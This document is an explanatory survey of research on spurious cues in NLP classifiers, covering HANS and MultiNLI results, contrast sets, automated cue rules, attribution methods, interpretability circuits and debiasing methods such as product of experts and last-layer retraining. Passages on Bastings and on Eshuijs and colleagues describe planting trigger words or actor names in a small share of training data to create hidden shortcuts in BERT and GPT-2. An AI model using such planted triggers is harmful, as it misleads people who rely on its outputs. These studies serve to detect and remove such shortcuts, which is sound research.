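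In toxic-comment classification, the better-pretrained model did slightly worse. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining overcomes word-overlap heuristics but doesn't teach a model to separate demographic identity from toxicity. BERT's overall accuracy on this task was 92.6%, an average that almost completely hides the problem.

The difference makes sense if pretraining mainly makes grammar easier to extract. A classifier needs grammar to reject a reversed sentence, but grammar helps less in deciding whether a comment about a religious group is hostile. A word that names the group remains very easy to detect however much text the model has seen. RoBERTa's extra web text may even have strengthened the association between some identities and hostile language. Nobody has tested these explanations on this dataset, and low worst-group accuracy can come from missing toxic comments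 as well as from treating an identity as a sign of toxicity. The comparison still shows that a good HANS score does not guarantee that a model avoids other shortcuts.

### Larger language models

Models much larger than BERT can learn cues from fine-tuning too. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models on data with different amounts of a spurious pattern. These are the accuracies in one of its instruction-following tests, for models trained on pairs of better and worse answers:

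| Model | 10% spurious data | 90% spurious data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 37.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 42.4% | 38.2% |

The drops are small and some may be noise, but there is no sign here that size protects a model. An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), extended Lovering and colleagues' finding to models that learn from scores for their outputs instead of labelled examples.

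A model prompted with instructions alone hasn't been fine-tuned on thousands of MultiNLI pairs, so it has had less opportunity to learn that dataset's cues. But prompting doesn't remove a tendency the model already has, as the Llama 2 chat model's mistakes on word overlap showed.

Examples in the prompt can also bring ambiguity back. If every positive film review in a prompt is labelled 1 and every negative restaurant review 0, the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. GPT-3 tended to interpret such labels as sentiment, according to earlier work that the reinforcement-learning study cites. Users often want this, but it would be a mistake if the task was to sort reviews by topic. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found that simple explanations in the prompt could influence which feature a model used. It also warns that extractability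 doesn't carry over straightforwardly to prompting, so Lovering and colleagues' measure can't simply be used to predict what a prompted model will do.

How a model learned to follow instructions also affects how much it relies on cues. *Think Twice* (2023) tested models on questions about a passage and measured how much more accurate they were when a cue pointed to the right answer. Flan-T5 and T0 had both trained on many tasks, but Flan-T5 relied on cues almost as little as people did, while T0 relied on them more than models fine-tuned on a dataset known to contain them.

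For current chatbots, a more relevant source of cues may be the data used to train them on which answers people prefer. Developers often train a reward model, a classifier that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, for surface patterns that predict the preferred answer. Markdown headers were predictive on factual questions, and teacher-like openings were predictive on mathematical ones. On safety questions, the odds ratio for apologetic refusals was 161. They didn't test whether any reward model relies on these patterns. Headers have no bearing on whether an answer is true, but not all of the patterns are spurious, because much of what a safety question tests is whether to refuse.

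## How to tell whether a trained classifier relies on a cue

To find out whether a trained classifier relies on a cue, researchers have to change something in the text or inside the model and see whether the output changes. A classifier may not use a cue that is present in the data, and partial-input tests and probes can't show whether it does, even with control tasks.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the cue

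*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that dataset creators also make small edits to some of their test examples, usually in ways that change the correct label. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set.

In one task used to build contrast sets, a classifier must decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The statement that school uniforms emphasize socio-economic divisions opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn at school. Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim reverses the label but leaves the statement, and any cue in it, unchanged. A classifier that relies only on the statement's critical tone gives both versions the same label, so it gets one right and the other wrong. On such pairs, its accuracy is 50%, but its consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it labels every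 version correctly, is zero.

RoBERTa scored 90.3% on the original examples of this task and 85.7% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 78.8%. On IMDb film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the originals, 84.2% on the edited versions and 77.8% for consistency. People did about equally well on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews weren't harder to understand.

BERT misclassified 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the versions that people had edited to express the opposite opinion. It got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. That is close to the sum of the two error rates, 22.0%, so it almost never got both versions of the same review wrong. Since the two versions have opposite labels, getting exactly one wrong means giving both the same label, which BERT did for more than one in five reviews.

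These failures don't show why BERT's answer stayed the same. Successes are even harder to interpret. In one review, the editor turned a "promising" premise into a "perfect" one, "copious" gags into "hilarious" ones, and a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience into one that succeeds. A classifier that only counted positive and negative words could get both versions right. Gardner and colleagues accept that contrast sets can show that a classifier is wrong near a particular example, but not that it is right.

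The editors of a contrast set don't use the classifier's output to choose their edits, whereas TextFooler, which Branco and colleagues used to swap synonyms, does. Most contrast-set edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take about 17 to 50 hours.

### Writing cues as rules

Testing whether a classifier relies on a particular cue requires removing the cue while keeping the text's meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this with UNMASK, which first finds cues worth testing.

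GPT-4o received 5,000 MultiNLI pairs without labels, in batches of 40, and was asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. It also had to write a line of code to detect each pattern, for example by checking whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrote rules that had errors. Removing faulty rules and duplicates left 172 of the 625 candidate rules.

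The next step was Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a rule and a label would be to coincide so often by chance. Suppose that 4 of 12 pairs are contradictions, and that a rule matches three pairs, all of them contradictions. There are 220 ways to pick three pairs out of 12, and only four of them pick nothing but contradictions:

$$p = \frac{\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{12}{3}} = \frac{4}{220} \approx 0.018$$

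A $p$ of 0.018 is less convincing when it comes from one of 516 tests, the number needed to check 172 rules against three labels. Even if none of the rules predicted anything, about 26 of those tests could give a $p$ below 0.05. Ravuru and Srivastava used a standard correction for this, which lowered the threshold to about 0.004. They also required each association to appear again in a separate 30% of the pairs. From the rules that passed, they picked ten that were strong, precise and common, and that didn't largely duplicate one another.

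None of this involves a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava next looked at pairs that match a rule but don't have the label it predicts, and checked whether BERT and RoBERTa gave them the rule's label too often. Both did for all ten rules. This still doesn't prove that the classifiers rely on the rules, because the pairs might have something else in common that misleads the classifiers.

### Removing the cue and keeping the meaning

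For the final test, GPT-4o rewrote pairs so that the rule no longer matched but the correct label stayed the same. One rule looks for "always", "all" or "every" in the premise together with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, a combination that goes with contradiction. This is one of the rewritten pairs, slightly shortened:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | In Nepal, both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, but all shikara towers are Hindu and all stupas are Buddhist. | In Nepal, both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, and shikara towers are Hindu while stupas are Buddhist. |
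| Hypothesis | Neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, as no one knows this style. | Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot use the pagoda form, as this style is unknown. |
| Label | Contradiction | Contradiction |

A program checked that the rule no longer matched, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without seeing the intended label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again. A human reviewer later examined 50 accepted NLI edits and found that 45 had kept their label.

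Let $x_j$ be the original text, $x'_j$ the edited one and $y$ the label that the cue predicts. The shift in the classifier's predicted probability is

$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)$$

A paired t-test then compares the average shift with the variation between pairs:

$$t = \frac{\overline{\Delta p}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the shifts and $n$ is the number of pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and a shift that large had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. Each verdict was the same in all three training runs:

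| Cue | Predicts | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all the words are shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
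| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
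| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The negation rule checks for 21 words, and its odds ratio of 2.86 is the figure that the paper's introduction gives for "never" alone.

### How much the verdicts prove

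BERT used nine cues, including all six that RoBERTa used, but these amount to fewer than nine separate shortcuts, because three measure word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words, and one measures length. When several cues occurred in the same pair, GPT-4o removed them together. The edit about temples removed four, so we can't tell from the resulting shift which of them mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each shift is an upper limit on what a single cue contributes.

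They take the last row of the table as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. That is true, but this cue is a poor example. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, more than removing two of the confirmed cues did. It failed the test because there were only 27 pairs and their shifts varied so much that the average would have had to reach about −12.5 points to count. Seven of the nine confirmed cues would have missed that mark. Every matching pair also has a negation word in its hypothesis, and both models rely on that cue.

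RoBERTa provides better evidence for the general point, because some of the edits that changed BERT's predictions barely affected RoBERTa's. For the cue that combines "there" or "is" with "no" or "none", $t$ was −3.13 for BERT and −0.11 for RoBERTa. For the other two cues that only BERT clearly used, RoBERTa's $t$ was −1.67 and −1.38, so it may have relied on them a little.

A bigger problem is that an edit never changes only the cue. To reduce word overlap without changing the label, GPT-4o has to replace shared words with different ones. If "dogs" in the hypothesis becomes "canines", labeling the pair correctly now requires matching "canines" to "dogs". Some of the 15-point drop could come from this harder inference, which would also make a careful reader less certain. Testing equally large edits that leave the overlap unchanged would help separate the two effects.

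Edits can also leave part of the cue in place. In the hypothesis about temples, GPT-4o replaced one negation with another, although its instructions ruled this out. The new hypothesis contains "cannot", which isn't on the rule's list of 21 negation words. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "no", the measured shift underestimates BERT's reliance on negation.

### Sentiment words and insults

On film reviews, all ten final rules matched expressions of opinion, such as "excellent", "worst" or "not enough". Ravuru and Srivastava could test five of them on a dataset of short reviews and eight on the longer IMDb reviews. None of the tested rules counted as a shortcut, and the average shifts were only −0.26 and −0.67 points, respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect.

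That is a good reason not to call these words spurious, but it doesn't explain why removing them had so little effect. More likely, the edited review still expresses the same opinion in other words, which the classifier also uses. When a classifier is confident, an edit can also change its label scores while barely changing the probability. If the score for "positive" is 8 higher than the score for "negative" and an edit cuts the difference to 6, the probability of "positive" falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%. The results also come from a single training run of BERT.

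Removing a cue and measuring how the prediction changes can show that a classifier uses the cue, but not whether the cue is spurious. By this test, both BERT and RoBERTa used all ten cues examined in online comments. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's predicted probability that a comment was toxic by 43.0 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 66.8. BERT used both kinds of words, though only the insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic.

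Film-review classifiers may still rely on shortcuts, even though no cues were confirmed for them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". None of the ten rules for IMDb covers ratings.

Some cues can't be written as rules. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) divides cues into occurrences of particular terms, styles and concepts. A rule can check for "honestly" and "frankly speaking", but a writing style or a topic has no fixed list of words. Ravuru and Srivastava name topic and style among the cues their method can't find. Their method can still check many simple cues, and a full run on MultiNLI costs about $10.

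### Which words moved the output

Attribution methods score each word in a text by how much it influenced the classifier's output. A developer can then look for high-scoring words that shouldn't matter, without having to list suspected cues in advance.

Many of these methods use gradients. The gradient for a word shows how strongly the score of a label, $f$, would react to a tiny change in each number of the word's vector $x_i$. One method takes the overall size of the gradient, and another multiplies the gradient by the vector itself:

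$$s_i^{\text{size}} = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert, \qquad s_i^{\text{product}} = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

Suppose a word's vector is (4, −3) and its gradient is (3, 4). The size of the gradient is 5, but its dot product with the vector is 12 − 12 = 0. The first method, which uses the size, could rank this word as the most important in the text, while the second, which uses the dot product, would give it no importance.

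Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, starts from an uninformative text $b$, for example one in which every word is a blank. It moves from there to the real text $x$ in $m$ steps and averages the gradients along the way:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

LIME, another popular method, hides random words in the text hundreds or thousands of times, records the classifier's prediction each time, and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. It does not use the classifier's gradients.

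These methods often disagree. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the name "Eastwood" gets the highest score of any word from the gradient's size, a middling score from integrated gradients, and the lowest from both LIME and the product. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on names could conclude that it did or that it didn't, depending on the method.

### Testing attribution with planted words

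To find out which method to trust, Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which they had planted shortcuts. They added invented words to copies of real texts, and these copies formed a sixth of the training data. In the simplest version, one word indicated the label "positive" and another "negative". In a second version, the words predicted the label only if a third word was also present, and in a third, the order of two words determined the label.

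BERT learned all of these shortcuts. It scored at least 99.7% on test texts in which only the planted words predicted the label, while BERT classifiers trained without planted words scored 50%. The planted words lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average, so an ordinary test score would not have revealed the shortcuts.

The researchers then checked whether the planted words came out on top of each method's ranking. This table shows the share of top places that went to planted words, across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut:

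| Attribution method for BERT | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 87% | 100% |
| LIME (good settings) | 59% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients (best settings) | 47% | 99% |
| Gradient times vector | 29% | 59% |
| Average of the gradient's numbers | 34% | 46% |

The simplest method, measuring the size of the gradient, worked best for BERT, but it doesn't always. On an older type of network, it found only about half of the planted words in most tests. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector, which worked badly for BERT, always found single planted words on that network, but found just 35% in one test where the shortcut involved two words. A developer should therefore test an attribution method on the same kind of model with a similar planted cue before trusting it.

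Even a perfect ranking shows only which words mattered. If a classifier predicts entailment because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, attribution may highlight several ordinary words and leave the reader to guess the rule that connects them. High scores for "not" and "good" in "not good" could mean that the classifier combined the two words correctly or that it reacted to each separately.

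### When nobody knows what the cue is

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the user doesn't know the cue in advance, using images instead of text. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate children's age groups from the X-rays.

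When an X-ray contained the tag, attribution methods highlighted it, but they often did so even for a normal network that didn't rely on the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the normal network was using a shortcut. The methods were also poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the highlighted areas on X-rays without the tag gave no sign of a problem. Their evidence is mixed, because for three of the four methods, the faulty and normal networks' highlights were only weakly similar on the researchers' own scale. But a developer who has only the faulty network cannot make that comparison.

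They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious cue:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
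| Attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful of the faulty classifier, but without a warning they didn't clearly reject it. Among people who were warned, only those who saw the importance of named concepts clearly rejected it. That method can test a suspected cue directly, but the user has to name the cue first.

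*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Even with better explanations, a developer working with text still has to look at examples that contain the cue. If the cue occurs in 0.3% of texts, a random sample of 100 has only about a 26% chance of including it.

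### Tracing an actor's name through GPT-2

Such rare cues can do a lot of damage. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained classifiers on about 25,000 short extracts from film reviews. They altered 0.3% of the training set by putting one actor's name into some of the positive extracts and another's into some of the negative ones. The classifiers used GPT-2, a text generator from 2019 that, unlike BERT, processes text from left to right.

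The classifiers labelled 84.1% of positive extracts correctly with the original names, and 54.3% when the name associated with negative reviews replaced the original. For negative extracts, swapping in the name associated with positive reviews reduced accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the names occurred in 1% of the training set, the classifiers misjudged every extract with a swapped name.

To find out how this works inside the model, Eshuijs and colleagues looked at attention heads. Each layer of such a model has several heads, which separately decide how much to take from each word and add the result to the vector that determines the label. If $a$ is what a head adds, and $w_{\text{pos}}$ and $w_{\text{neg}}$ are the weights for the two labels, the head's direct push towards "positive" is

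$$a \cdot (w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}})$$

A head that pushes strongly towards one label might do so whatever the name is. To check, the researchers ran the model on the same extract twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name of the same length. They then repeated the first run but replaced the output of one part of the model with that part's output from the second run. If the prediction changed, that part had been passing on the effect of the name.

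Most of the effect went through one head near the end of the model, with smaller contributions from two others. These heads attended more to the planted name than to random names. An early layer first turned the name into information they could use. Copying this pathway's activity from a run with the planted name into a run with a random name reproduced 11.0 of the 19.5 points of accuracy lost on positive extracts and 11.4 of the 16.6 points gained on negative ones. A good part of the shortcut must therefore run outside this pathway.

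The wrong name lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points. Switching off the heads that pushed strongly towards either label cut this drop to 6 points, almost all of it on negative extracts. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point, so the classifier could do without these heads on ordinary reviews.

Eshuijs and colleagues also turned the heads into an attribution method. It separated planted names from random ones more clearly than LIME did, and it needed one run of the model instead of 3,000. They describe the heads as reaching a decision before the model has processed the whole text. That fits GPT-2, where a name's vector can contain information only about the name and the words before it. In BERT, the vector also contains information about the words after it, so it would be harder to tell whether a head was responding to the name or to the opinion around it. The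 experiment also tested only one kind of cue, which the researchers knew in advance.

### Removing a gender cue from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to remove a cue without using any examples that contradict it. They trained a classifier, a simple layer on top of the small text generator Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did.

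On balanced data with men and women in both professions, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 24.4% in the group where it did worst.

Individual numbers in a model's vectors rarely have a clear meaning, so Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rewrite a vector $x$ as a sum of a few features out of a very large set:

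$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one recognizable thing, $f_i$ is how strongly it is present, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to capture. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature to zero, and found 67 features that mattered. They looked at the texts in which each feature was strongest and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these, for example, made female-associated words more likely in biographies of women. They then set all 55 to zero:

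| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that the classifier had relied on gender and that Pythia's vectors also contained the information about profession it needed. Retraining on the same one-sided data worked almost as well as training on balanced data. Removing 55 individual numbers instead of features helped much less, with 41.5% accuracy in the worst group, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose those numbers.

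Marks and colleagues present the method as a way to remove cues that nobody knows about in advance. The experiment doesn't fully test this, because the people judging the features had set up the gender cue themselves. A fairer test would follow Adebayo and colleagues and give the features to people who hadn't heard about the cue. The method also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and it can't explain what the autoencoder misses. Here the features missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the vectors.

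Other researchers have since turned the procedure into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) measures how much of the possible improvement in accuracy comes from removing features:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

With the figures for profession before retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the standard version gives results for removing between 2 and 500 features. A program chooses the features related to an attribute the researchers specify, such as gender. The score therefore measures how cleanly someone can remove a known cue, not whether someone inspecting the features would have found it.

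## Training classifiers to rely less on cues

Marks and colleagues removed a gender cue from a classifier they had already trained. Most other methods of reducing reliance on cues, known as debiasing, change the training data or the way error is measured during training. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) penalized a model older than BERT whenever its vector for the hypothesis made the label easy to guess without the premise. After training on SNLI, the model beat a normally trained one on nine of 12 test sets, mostly by less than two points, and lost up to 2.3 points on SNLI itself. They chose the strength of the penalty separately for each test set, using labelled examples from the same source, so a developer without such examples can expect smaller gains.

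### Combining BERT with a cue-only classifier

A common approach for BERT starts with a simple classifier that sees only the cue, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never". The developer then trains BERT, but measures the error of the two classifiers' combined prediction. In the version called a product of experts, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested on several tasks, the combined probability of label $k$ is

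$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

where $p_k$ is BERT's probability for the label and $b_k$ is the cue-only classifier's. Training adjusts only BERT at this stage, and BERT works alone afterwards.

Suppose that 60% of the hypotheses with "never" are contradictions, 20% are neutral and 20% are entailed, and that the cue-only classifier gives exactly these probabilities. BERT could ignore "never" and give each label a third, or it could learn the same 60%, 20% and 20%. These are the average errors on such hypotheses:

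| What BERT does | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores "never" | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Relies on "never" | 0.95 | 1.08 |

Learning the cue lowers BERT's error in ordinary training, but it raises the error of the product because the same evidence is counted twice. The combined probability of contradiction rises to 82%, although only 60% of the pairs are contradictions. BERT can do better only by finding information that the cue doesn't provide. If it reads a neutral pair correctly and gives "neutral" 80% and the other labels 10% each, the combined probability of "neutral" is 0.16 / 0.24, or 67%, compared with 20% from the cue-only classifier.

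Multiplying the probabilities is justified if, among examples with the same label, the cue is unrelated to the rest of the text. In that case

$$p(k \mid \text{text}) \propto \frac{p(k \mid \text{cue})\; p(k \mid \text{rest of the text})}{p(k)}$$

and the denominator makes no difference when all labels are equally common. BERT then learns the part that depends on the rest of the text.

Clark and colleagues also tested a case where the assumption fails, using an older kind of model. They started each MultiNLI hypothesis with a token that usually matched the label and ended it with another that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was random, the label it indicated should have received a third of the probability, but the trained model gave it only 22.5%. The model had learned to cancel out the cue-only classifier's mistakes, and it kept doing so when used without that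 classifier.

A variant fixed this by learning how much weight to give the cue-only classifier on each example. With random tokens in the test data, it scored 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the plain product and 63.2% for ordinary training. But this variant can learn to give the cue-only classifier no weight, which amounts to ordinary training. With BERT, it improved the HANS score by only 1.6 points.

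The plain product raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered its MultiNLI score from 84.2% to 83.0%. The cue-only classifier measured word overlap, so Clark and colleagues had to know which shortcut HANS would test. He, Zha and Wang (2019) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. Their method also starts with a model of known cues, then trains a second model on what the first leaves unexplained.

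### Giving more weight to examples that contradict the cue

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, rather than adjusting BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues gave each example a weight of $1 - b_y$, where $b_y$ is the cue-only classifier's probability for the correct label. In the example with "never", contradictions get a weight of 0.4 and the other pairs get 0.8. BERT scored 69.2% on HANS with this method, slightly more than with the product of experts.

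Reweighting needs examples that the cue-only classifier gets wrong. In another artificial dataset, the added token usually ruled out one label but didn't indicate which of the other two was correct. The cue-only classifier gave the correct label a probability of about 50% for almost every example, so the weights were nearly all the same. Reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the product of experts reached 77.3%.

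Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, focused training on whichever group of examples currently has the highest average error:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The six MultiNLI groups combine the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word in the hypothesis. The smallest group, entailed hypotheses with negation, had only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

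Worst-group training barely helped at first. BERT's accuracy on its worst group was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with worst-group training. Both versions labeled at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, so there was almost no error left to focus on. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training earlier, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with ordinary training and 77.7% with worst-group training. Average accuracy was 1.4 points lower with worst-group training, at 81.4%.

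This seems to conflict with Tu and colleagues' finding that BERT does better on HANS after longer training. The results may differ because worst-group training concentrates on the rare counterexamples from the start.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier may have learned the right feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found this in classifiers of bird photos. In one training set, every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. The classifier trained on it had an accuracy of 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background. This worst-group accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the classifier could recognize the birds.

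They therefore keep the rest of the model fixed and retrain the last layer on a small balanced set of examples, $B$, in which the cue doesn't predict the label. For BERT, with the CLS vector $C(x)$ and the table of weights $W$, this means finding

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell\big(W C(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where the last term discourages large weights. The retraining is very cheap, but it can't add information that the vectors lack. In harder tests with networks that had no pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the right feature unless the cue predicted the label perfectly and was also much simpler than the feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst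 group, but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious cues.

### A comparison on two tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods on inference and toxic comments, using the cues that UNMASK had found. Their weighted product of experts also gives more weight to rare combinations of a cue and a label. These are BERT's average accuracies over three runs:

| Training method | HANS | MultiNLI, worst group | Toxic comments, worst group |
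|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 73.2% | 64.7% |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 56.8% | 68.6% | 67.0% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | No gain | 37.9% | 71.8% |

The weighted product raised the HANS score by 12.6 points and lowered the MultiNLI score by at most 1.2. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, accuracy rose from 10% to 55% for lexical overlap, from 1% to 19% for subsequences and from 5% to 35% for constituents. BERT still wrongly labelled about four in five of these subsequence pairs as entailment. The paper reports that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97%, but its overall scores imply a figure closer to 93%.

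The gain also looks large partly because this BERT started so low. Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored 62.4% on HANS, and Tu and colleagues got 62.5% just by training for longer. BERT with the weighted product scored 65.0%, which is only a little better than that and well below the 74.5% that RoBERTa scored without debiasing. RoBERTa with the weighted product reached 78.6%.

For toxic comments, retraining the last layer worked best. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose more, from 55.7% to 72.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 70.1% using hand-labelled groups, so UNMASK's automatic rules seem to be an adequate substitute for hand labelling.

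It is less clear whether the classifiers stopped treating identities as signs of toxicity. The balanced groups also contain equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. If toxic comments are rare in the original training data, this balance alone makes a classifier more likely to predict "toxic", which raises worst-group accuracy when the worst group consists of toxic comments it had missed. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried groups based on single words that predict toxicity, and worst-group accuracy still rose to 68.2%, although the words with the highest PMI were all insults. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with identity.

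The same method hurt performance on MultiNLI. The worst group consists of just 87 neutral pairs with a negation word. Ordinary BERT got 54 of them right on average, and BERT with a retrained last layer got 33. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the NLI cues are spread across three labels in a way that one layer can't correct, whereas the toxicity classifier's vectors already separate the classes well. The method may also be capable of better results than this test shows, because Ravuru and Srivastava took the balanced examples from the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that examples the model hasn't trained on work much better.

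Ravuru and Srivastava then repeated their cue-removal test on debiased versions of BERT. Removing a cue still shifted the predictions, but by 62% less after last-layer retraining and 52% less after training with a product of experts. These reductions may overstate the progress, because a classifier that became less confident in all its predictions would also show smaller shifts.

### Learning what stays the same across sources

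The methods so far require someone to identify the cue, or at least the examples that contradict it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead needs training data from several sources, called environments. It looks for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. Grunenwald and colleagues used a practical version that adds a penalty to the error $R^e$ in each environment $e$:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(f_\theta) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w f_\theta)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

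Here $f_\theta$ gives the label scores, $w$ is a single number that multiplies all of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if scaling the scores slightly up or down wouldn't reduce the error in any environment.

Suppose a cue matches one of two labels 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier trained on an equal mixture learns to give that label a probability of 80% when the cue is present, which makes it overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. The derivatives for the two environments are 0.139 and −0.139, and their squares add up to 0.038. With $\lambda = 100$ the penalty is 3.8, ten times the 0.39 by which the cue reduces the combined error. A feature that was right 80% of the time in both environments would incur no penalty.

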